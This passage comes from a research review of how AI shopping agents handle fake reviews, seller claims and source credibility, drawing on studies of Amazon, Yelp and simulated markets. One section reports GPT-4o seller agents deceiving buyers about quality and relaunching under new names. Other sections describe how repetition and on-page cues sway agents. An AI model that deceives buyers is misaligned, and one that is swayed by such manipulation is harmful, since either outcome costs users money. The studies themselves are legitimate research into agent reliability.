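This method can't measure the total number of fake reviews, because if chains also post fakes, the true number is higher than the difference between the two types of hotel. The method also assumes that the two sites' users have the same taste in hotels. If TripAdvisor attracted people who love small independent hotels, their honest praise would look like fake reviews. But a difference in taste wouldn't easily explain the extra bad reviews of neighboring hotels, so those reviews are some of the more convincing evidence in the study.

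Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the reviews that Yelp's filter rejected as fake. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work* puts the share that Yelp filters out at about 16%. Luca and Zervas found more filtered reviews on the pages of businesses with low ratings, independent restaurants and restaurants with close competitors. Their result depends on the filter's accuracy, because skilful fakes that get past it count as honest and odd but sincere reviews that it rejects count as fake. If the filter is better at catching amateurs, the study will overstate the share of fake reviews that come from small restaurants.

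### Bought reviews on Amazon

The most direct evidence comes from the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) joined groups in which sellers offered to refund anyone who bought their product and gave it five stars. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, typically around $6. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified roughly 1,500 products, and the researchers tracked their ratings and sales on Amazon.

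The sellers who bought reviews weren't obviously desperate or selling bad products. When they were first seen recruiting reviewers, their products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competitors, although earlier campaigns may have contributed to that. Only 8% of the products had no reviews. After recruiting began, new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average new rating rose by about 0.11 stars. The increase in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the increase in sales lasted longer.

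Many of these sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the rise in sales isn't all due to the reviews. But bought reviews do increase sales. In March 2020 Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, and 74 products happened to have started recruiting at about that time, so they gained little from it. Their sales rank (where a higher number means fewer sales) ended up about 45% higher than that of the other products.

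Paid reviews appear to mislead buyers. Sherry He and colleagues found that after sellers' review-buying campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose and average ratings fell below where they had started. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after it stopped. Some of those reviewers may have been trying to bring down an inflated average, but they had still bought something worse than they expected. This pattern is the opposite of what some economists have argued, which is that sellers of good products might buy the most reviews for the same reason that they might advertise the most.

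Costs also give the seller of a product that costs less to make more reason to buy reviews, whereas a warranty favors the seller of a better product. He and colleagues calculate that if a $25 product costs $15 to make, one bought review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales, compared with 8.1 for a better version that costs $20 to make.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, half of them within 53 days of posting and many much later. The deleted reviews are a useful guide to which cues an agent should ignore:

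- 98% of them carried the "verified purchase" label, against 96% of the reviews that stayed up. The reviewers really had bought the product, with the seller's money.
- They were longer on average and had nearly twice as many photos.

In the Yelp study, longer reviews were less likely to be filtered. But paid reviewers on Amazon had instructions to write at length, so detail no longer counts in a review's favour there.

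This study misses sellers who recruit reviewers more privately, and it can't show what share of all Amazon products have bought reviews. The assistants knew which products sellers were recruiting reviewers for, but not which reviews came from that recruiting, so the 43% reflects what Amazon suspected and may be too high or too low. Some of the "competitors" were probably buying reviews too.

### Rings, new names and last sales

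Bought reviews corrupt the ratings of one product. Other attacks exploit the way reputation systems keep track of people.

The simplest is to create many accounts that vouch for each other. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time. Requiring a purchase before each rating makes such rings more expensive, and weighting raters by their standing makes them less effective. (Audits of deployed assistants have looked for coordinated accounts that promote products in a similar way.)

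A seller with a bad reputation can also start again under a new name. Under the beta formula, a seller with 2 good ratings and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, while a new account scores 0.5, so the seller gains by switching. Resnick and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick (2001) for the point that buyers therefore have to put sellers without any feedback at some disadvantage. Suppose that 70 of every 100 new accounts belong to real newcomers, who deliver what they promise 90% of the time, and 30 belong to returning cheats, who do so 40% of the time. An agent should then give a new account a score of 0.75. That score is calibrated but unfair to the honest newcomers, and a discount like this may partly explain why Swanson's new names earned less. A platform that checks sellers' identity documents could reduce the penalty by keeping the cheats from coming back.

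In the third attack, a seller builds up trust and then exploits it. A seller who has made 100 good sales and then cheats five buyers in a row still scores 0.94. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving older ratings less weight. If each rating counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the same seller drops to 0.58. The drawback is that the score then reflects only about ten ratings' worth of history, so even a perfect seller can't get above 0.92. They also suggest giving more weight to ratings of expensive sales, because 100 satisfied buyers of $5 cables are poor evidence of how a seller will handle a $300 headphone sale.

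Sellers behave worse before they leave a marketplace. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they quit.

### A market of language models

Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o ran all ten sellers and all ten buyers. Each simulation lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran it five times. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller could pass off a low-quality product as a high-quality one, which earned it a profit of $6 instead of the $4 from a real high-quality product and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers saw each seller's ratings but learned the true quality only after paying.

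In a second version, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a warrant, an $8 stake. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss.

| Average per market | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| High-quality claims that were true | 83% | 96% |
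| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

The comparison that makes warrants look so successful is unfair to ratings, because buyers in every version of the market bought everything on offer, even from sellers with bad ratings. A bad rating therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, and Lei and colleagues show that cheating on every sale would have been the most profitable strategy. The sellers cheated far less than that, possibly because they had read in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

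It's also unclear whether the warrants worked through their penalties. Multiplying the number of sales of each kind by the profit on each gives exactly the totals of $1,625 for sellers and $1,485 for buyers, with no stake changing hands. So the deceptive sellers probably left the warrant off, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the penalties. Sellers could easily have kept cheating by leaving the warrant off, since everything sold anyway. Most didn't, so some of the improvement may come from instructions that dwelt on penalties for false advertising.

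The baseline was also unstable. In another set of runs with ratings only, sellers listed 132 deceptive items per market instead of 46. When the researchers posted messages about rising fees, price wars or debts, which should have encouraged cheating, the number fell to between 7 and 10. The spread across these runs is wider than the drop that Lei and colleagues credit to warrants.

With ratings only, 83% of claims of high quality were true, so accepting one earned a buyer $2.60 on average, compared with $1 for a product honestly advertised as low quality. It was therefore generally reasonable to accept such claims. Buying from every seller regardless of record was probably a mistake, but we can't tell how much it cost buyers without results for individual sellers.

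When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, all of them said they would switch to low quality if the market were about to close and their reputation would be lost. After many bad reviews, 63% of answers favoured reopening under a new name. But each question described the trick and offered it as one of two options, and the models had been told to maximise profit. The answers are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o, now an old model, understands these attacks than that it would think of them unprompted. However, the sellers did reopen under new names about 11 times per market.

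### What the law forbids

Buying reviews was already risky when He and colleagues collected their data. The FTC had brought a case in 2019 against a company that bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement. The rules have since become more specific.

In the United States, the FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and presenting a review site as independent of the company that controls it. Each knowing violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies under the rule.

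Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones since April 2025. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Under the older law, it obtained commitments from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to act against businesses that inflate their ratings.

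In the European Union, Directive 2019/2161 has applied since May 2022, and national authorities enforce it. It bans fake reviews and requires traders who show reviews to explain whether and how they make sure that the reviewers bought or used the product. An agent can use that explanation to judge a shop's ratings, which deserve less trust if the shop admits to no checks.

Bans work best on sellers that a regulator can reach. He et al. found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those sellers were in mainland China. Rules for platforms may therefore reduce the number of fakes more than penalties for sellers do. None of these laws addresses dissatisfied buyers who don't leave reviews.

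### What 4.7 stars should tell an agent

Suppose a pair of headphones has 200 reviews, 185 with five stars and 15 with one, for an average of 4.7. (Real reviews are more spread out, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) The table shows what the genuine reviews look like if the seller bought some of the five-star ones.

| Share bought | Genuine reviews | Genuine average | Genuine reviews with one star |
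|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4.70 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 160 | 4.63 | 9% |
| 43% | 114 | 4.47 | 13% |
| 70% | 60 | 4.00 | 25% |

The 43% is the share of reviews that Amazon deleted for products seen recruiting, so it is a plausible figure for a seller that buys reviews and much too high for a typical one. The average falls by only 0.23 stars in that case, but this matters because ratings are so close together. Among the competing products that He and colleagues examined, the median was 4.3 and a quarter had 4.6 or more. The headphones would drop from the top quarter to somewhere above the middle. (Experiments in simulated shops have measured how strongly agents react to differences of this size.)

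Bought positive reviews lower the visible share of one-star reviews, so an agent that suspects that 43% of the reviews were bought should divide that share by 0.57, which raises it by about 75%.

An agent usually doesn't know whether a seller bought reviews, so it has to allow for the possibility. Suppose half of the headphones on sale are good and that, without bought reviews, 40% of good pairs and 8% of bad ones would reach 4.7 stars. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a 4.7 rating should raise the agent's belief that a pair is good from 0.5 to 0.83. If 10% of the makers of good pairs and 25% of the makers of bad ones buy enough reviews to reach 4.7 regardless, then 46% of good pairs and 31% of bad ones display that rating. The ratio falls to 1.5, which makes the rating no stronger as evidence than the affiliate site's praise in the earlier example, and the agent's belief should rise only to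 0.60. The result depends most on how much more often the makers of bad products buy reviews, which no study has measured across a whole market.

An agent can judge reviews better by checking their dates. Around paid campaigns, He and colleagues found a burst of five-star reviews followed by a run of one-star reviews. The platform has also had more time to delete fake reviews from several months ago than from last week, though a new product won't have older reviews.

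Even a genuine average rating of 4.7 is mainly evidence that owners were pleased with what they got for the price. If the user needs 30 hours of battery life with noise cancelling on, three reviews from owners who timed the battery on a long flight are more useful than the average of all 200 reviews.

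## Laboratory tests of how language models weigh sources

A calibrated agent should usually believe a claim of "30 hours" more when it comes from a tester than when it comes from a seller. Researchers can test whether a language model does this by showing it the same claim twice and changing only who makes it. Any consistent difference in its answers comes from the source. But these tests involve little of what a shopping agent does. In most of them, the model reads a few paragraphs and then gives a number or picks an option, without searching, opening another page or spending money.

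### Advice and spied answers

Wu and colleagues, who use the rational model of vigilance as a benchmark, first tested whether a language model treats a statement meant to influence it differently from one it overhears. They adapted a two-player game in which players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and work out how many more are blue. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets harder ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either the first player's advice, which need not be honest, or the first player's actual answer, which it has "spied". It can then change its guess.

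GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further toward spied answers than toward advice, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. People did the same, but they moved only slightly further toward a spied answer (37% of the way) than toward advice (34%).

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's guess in three of four cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can inflate trust in what others say. But deferring may have been sensible when the other player had an easier picture, because the models' own first guesses were usually wrong. GPT-4o's were right only 16–18% of the time and Claude's 41–43%, compared with 55% for people.

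### Four speakers, four incentives

In the second experiment, someone recommends a credit card called DoubleCash. The speaker is the listener's romantic partner, close friend or neighbour, or a stranger, and earns a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. In two other stories, a doctor receives money from a drug company for prescribing its drug, and an estate agent works on commission. For each of the 16 combinations of relationship and bonus, the language model rated from 0 to 100 how good the offer is, how much the speaker would benefit from the bonus, and how much the speaker cares about the listener.

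Wu and colleagues used the rational model to predict the first rating, that of the offer, from the last two, which they entered as the speaker's reward and benevolence. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings of the offer, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
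|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the four large models that scored highest. R1's correlation was 0.793 when the prompt put the model in the listener's place, but −0.141 when a user told the same story and asked for its opinion, which is closer to a shopping agent's position. The correlation dropped by only about 0.1 for o1 and o3-mini. All three are early reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the ones that agents use today.

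The set-up also made vigilance easy because the model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation. Once it has rated the same card for a friend who earns nothing and a stranger who earns $1,000, it can easily tell what the experimenter is varying, whereas a product page gives it no such comparison.

### What a correlation of 0.91 means

GPT-4o's score measures whether its ratings of products follow from its ratings of the speakers. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o was right 91% of the time, because DoubleCash doesn't exist and no rating of it can be right or wrong. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o trusted anyone by the right amount, because the rational model takes the language model's own trust ratings as given. A language model that rated strangers on commission as selfless could still get a high score if its product ratings also followed their recommendations.

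Correlation also doesn't measure how much a model discounts each speaker's claim. Suppose the rational model predicts ratings of 40, 50, 60 and 70 for a card that four different speakers recommend. A language model that answers 70, 80, 90 and 100 is 30 points too high every time, and one that answers 54, 55, 56 and 57 gives nearly the same rating whoever the speaker is. Both sets of ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with the rational model's.

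### Three hundred YouTube sponsorships

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the brand names from 300 real YouTube sponsor messages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Across 12 combinations of language model and prompt, the correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

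Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to distraction, since real messages contain much besides the speaker's motives. When they compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest quarter, the correlation was higher for the short ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. With one prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the short transcripts and 0.00 for the long ones. In the other two comparisons, both correlations were zero to 15 decimal places. Varied ratings would be very unlikely to produce that by chance, so the fitted rational model may have predicted the same rating for every video in those groups.

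A correlation near zero doesn't establish that the models were gullible, because two features of the test could have lowered it even without distraction. First, all the speakers were YouTubers with a sponsor, whereas in the credit card story they ranged from a partner with no bonus to a stranger with a $1,000 bonus. When speakers differ less, their motives explain less of the variation in ratings, even for a perfectly vigilant judge. Second, the messages described real products, from a VPN service to a nutrition drink. A good judge would rate those differently whoever was promoting them, but the rational model's predictions depend only on the speaker.

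Adding a one-sentence reminder to consider why the channel was recommending the product, with attention to "their intentions and incentives", raised the correlation in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight. The largest increase was from −0.01 to 0.31. Even at 0.31, the rational model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 83% for GPT-4o in the second experiment. The reminder brought the product ratings closer to what the models' own trust ratings implied, but it may not have made them more accurate, because a model could get the same result by marking down good products from channels it distrusts.

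*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared models' confidence with their accuracy, using questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated more confidence when supporting evidence came from a reputable authority than when it came from an anonymous post, but their accuracy and calibration did not always improve. The bigger problem was false evidence, which cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions from 67% to 57% while its average stated confidence fell only from 85% to 83%. This is miscalibrated trust in the strict sense, but GPT-3.5 is now very old, and nobody was trying to profit from the evidence.

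### When two pages disagree

Much of the early research on how models handle conflicting evidence ignored the source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they gave a model one real web passage supporting "yes" and another supporting "no", and recorded which one its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

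Passages that closely matched the question tended to win. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised a passage's win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made no difference or lowered it. A headphone seller can add a similar line for free by putting the shopper's likely question at the top of the page.

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often couldn't tell who had written a passage. They also tested models from 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Later work named the sources and found that models respond strongly to them. It also confirmed that superficial features of the text can outweigh better evidence.

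For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair differ on one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. Thirteen open-weight models (which anyone can download), all from 2024 and 2025, answered a multiple-choice question about that fact, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person.

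The measure of a model's preference is how much naming the sources changes the probability it gives an answer. If a model gives one of two answers a 50% probability without sources, and 65% when a newspaper supports that answer and a private person supports the other, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

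Ranking the government first seems reasonable for a date of birth, which a civil registry would have on file. But the facts are fictional, so nobody can say how many points the agency should get. The ranking reflects which sources tend to know or check facts, and none of them sells anything. A model could therefore rank them correctly and still accept a manufacturer's battery figure at face value.

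When neither table has a source, there is no reason to prefer one over the other, so the right answer is that the question can't be settled. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues then paired an answer from a government agency, the most trusted source, with a conflicting answer from social media users, and gave the users' answer extra support in three ways.

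| Support for the users' answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

All the models switched to the users' answer when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same person. They kept the government's answer when the table appeared only once, under two names.

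The models reacted five times as strongly to a copy as to a second name, even though a copy adds no evidence. This is an error whichever answer is true, so it is some of the clearest evidence of miscalibration in these studies.

A manufacturer's press release published on five sites would probably sway these models. Software can delete exact duplicates before the model reads them, but reworded copies are harder to remove.

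Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining worked better. They gave Gemma-3-4B, a small model, pairs of tables without repetition, then trained a copy of it to produce the same probabilities as the original even when one of the tables appeared twice.

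When the retrained model was prompted to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government agency's claim fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 21.5 points of its original 29.6-point preference for the agency. The training also carried over to kinds of sources it had not included. One risk is that the retrained model treats two users with separate tables more like two users above a single table, so it may give too little weight to people who reached the same answer independently.

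### Stated and acted trust

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show how it will choose between them. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models about 15 contrasts each, such as newspaper against private person, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. Wan and colleagues had already found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with whether the model sided with that passage.

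Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found the same problem with real names. They tested 12 models, and how closely the models' choices matched their stated rankings varied widely. In a test with news articles, telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their bias and sometimes strengthened it. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), six leading models could judge an adviser's intentions accurately but still followed malicious advice.

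These results also limit what we can conclude about agents from Wu and colleagues' scores. All the ratings in their second and third experiments are the models' stated judgments, and a model that rates a paid recommendation cautiously might still buy the product.

### A charitable view of other people's motives

Listeners must suspect a speaker's motive before they can discount a claim because of it. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) compared the motives that models and people attribute to a whistleblower. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Respondents rated from 1 to 6 how far each of four motives explained Dr Bauer's behaviour.

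When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model, rated his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did and his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated his self-interest lower than people did, by 0.10 to 1.46 points.

A model might give such ratings because it detects little self-interest, or because it has learned not to report what it detects. Wu and Shi used linear probes to distinguish between these explanations. A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from a weighted sum of these numbers.

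Wu and Shi trained theirs on 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating. They put the probe's reading and the rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported to the clinic:

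| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the gaps between Gemma's ratings of Dr Bauer and the probe readings of its activations were small and could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the activations held more suspicion than the ratings showed. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the readings.

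The self-interest result is less secure than it appears in the table. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a job, the self-interest rating rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a text implies without stating, as product pages usually do.

Gemma could suggest bad motives when the story gave a reason for them. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explaining his behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in 8.5–16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma mentioned it in at most 1% of answers. When an added sentence gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%.

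If models are as charitable to sellers, the effect could be large. In the worked example of a speaker on commission, raising the speaker's benevolence from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the belief that its recommendation was right from 0.53 to 0.89. An agent that overestimated benevolence by that much would fail to apply most of the discount. But Wu and Shi didn't test sellers, and a whistleblower who exposes fraud is unusually sympathetic. The grudge result suggests that a visible commission might be enough to make a model suspicious, in which case sites that don't disclose a commission would be the greater danger.

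### Trust in a shop's name

Some of language models' source preferences are sensible. Khan and colleagues gave models product descriptions that differed only in the shop's name. The models chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Other preferences had no sensible basis. Models gave different weight to a source's age depending on whether the prompt stated its age or its founding year.

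Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether these preferences hold in real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, they gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. The models searched the web and selected items from the results. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the lists so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones.

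They then paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. The agent typically picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the agent avoided, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

Song and colleagues also swapped the site labels while keeping the text the same, because the sites' items might differ in ways the list of requirements doesn't capture. In shopping, a product's selection rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher with a preferred site's label than with an avoided site's label.

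A shop's record is evidence about whatever a listing leaves out, so using the shop's name isn't always a mistake. When a listing gave no price, the agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Song and colleagues didn't check whether the agents were right about which shops are cheap.

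Such beliefs can come from training. Song and colleagues invented shops and trained three small models on pairs of products in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when they could compare the products directly and both met the request equally well.

These experiments measure favouritism between shops that all want to make a sale, so they don't test whether an agent gives less weight to a shop's claims about its own goods. The agents also had no budget and stopped once they had selected an item, so we can't infer from the results how much more an agent would pay to buy from a shop it prefers.

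## Experiments with agents in simulated shops

In a simulated shop, an agent looks at listings and puts one in a cart, so researchers can measure how much a cue changes the choice and how much extra the agent will pay to follow it. Most of these experiments assign cues at random, so an agent may not be making a mistake even when a cue has a very large effect on its choice, as with the "best seller" badge in the first example.

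### Do agents follow cues more than people do?

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They opened two products from a replica of an online shop in separate browser tabs and had each of 17 models put the better one in the cart. In two-thirds of the trials, the software added one of ten sentences below one product's title. Some were sales lines ("This product is a best seller!"), and others were useful facts or offers, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free".

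The experiment had over 80,000 trials. In the original condition, the two products' prices could differ by up to 50% and their ratings by up to 10 points out of 100. Cherep and colleagues then repeated it with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with equal ratings and equal prices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
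|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 53 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |

Thirty people took part online and made 50 choices each. Their shifts ranged from 4 points for product order to 10 for the added sentence, and only the sentence had a statistically significant effect.

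The results reflect less badly on agents than Cherep and colleagues suggest when they conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people. People saw only the original condition, where 9 of the 17 models responded less to the added sentence than people did. Many of the largest effects are also sensible. If two products differ only in price, a shopper should always take the cheaper one, so Llama 4 Maverick's 93 points are close to ideal. The 5-point effect of a higher rating on people may only mean that they hurried.

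The added sentence mattered most when the agent had little else to go on, which is how an agent should treat weak evidence. For o3, its effect rose from 8 points to 48 once ratings and prices were equal. The agents' response to the size of a difference is more worrying, because in a follow-up test a doubled price or a one-point gap in ratings had only a modest effect. Cherep and colleagues conclude that even small differences trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response.

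The most effective sentence was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a real review site. The agents in the experiment had only the two product pages, but an agent on the open web should check that claim, since it could do so in one step.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six models a line about the user's view of expert recommendations. If the line said the user didn't trust them, an added endorsement had almost no effect. If it said the user valued them highly, the agents almost always chose the endorsed product and largely ignored price and rating. An agent should respect such a preference, but the preference doesn't make a seller's claim about experts any more likely to be true. If the user values expert advice, the agent has more reason to check that the experts gave it.

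### Ratings and endorsements

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested the separate effects of more influences at once. Their simulator, ACES, shows an agent a page of eight listings based on real Amazon products, arranged in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions, attaching tags at random, and changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The agent then chose one product for a user with no particular requirements.

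They fitted a conditional logit model to the choices. It gives each listing a score:

U = position + tags + β₁ × ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The product effect captures whatever else makes an item attractive, such as its brand. The probability of choosing listing *j* is its share of the exponentiated scores:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
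|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (vs bottom) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (vs fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column (vs fourth) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column (vs fourth) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
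| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

(The coefficients between −0.11 and 0.02 could be due to chance.)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the platform's "Overall Pick" endorsement has a coefficient of 1.060, which means it multiplies the odds that Claude chooses a product by exp(1.060), or 2.9. If Claude would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the endorsement would raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. From the same 10%, the endorsement would raise the probability to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

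Dividing the endorsement's effect by the price coefficient gives the price increase it would offset. An endorsed seller could charge 92% more without losing sales when the shopper is Claude, 65% more when it is GPT-4.1 and 138% more when it is Gemini. Whether the agents trust the endorsement too much depends on how well the platform chooses which products to endorse, and the platform has its own interests in which products sell.

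An extra 0.1 stars raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 15% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 16% with Gemini, so bought reviews are valuable. In the earlier example, buying 43% of a product's reviews lifted its average from 4.47 to 4.70 stars. If the fitted model holds over that range, a product that would be chosen 10% of the time at its genuine rating would be chosen 26% of the time with Claude, 43% with GPT-4.1 and 28% with Gemini.

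### Putting a price on a cue

How often a cue wins says little about how strong it is. If two products are otherwise identical, the slightest reason to prefer one can decide every choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measure a cue's price-equivalent, the price premium at which a model picks the product with the cue only half the time over a matched product. The procedure is as follows:

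1. Take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add the cue to one description.
2. Ask the model 24 times which it would recommend, with "Left" or "Right" as the only permitted answers. Put the cue on each product, and on each side, equally often.
3. Repeat this for six pairs of products, which gives 144 answers, and calculate the share that favour the product with the cue.
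4. Raise that product's price by 2%, then by 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, and repeat the questions at each price.
5. Find the two neighbouring premiums between which the share drops below 50%, and draw a straight line between them. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the line crosses 50%.

When headphones were labeled "Only a few left in stock", GPT-4o chose them 95% of the time at equal price. Judging from the published result, that share fell to about 39% when they cost 2% more. If the decline is linear, the share reaches 50% after 45 points of the 56-point drop, at a premium of about 1.6% (2% × 45/56). The label is therefore worth about $2 on a $130 pair.

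| Sentence added to the headphones | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
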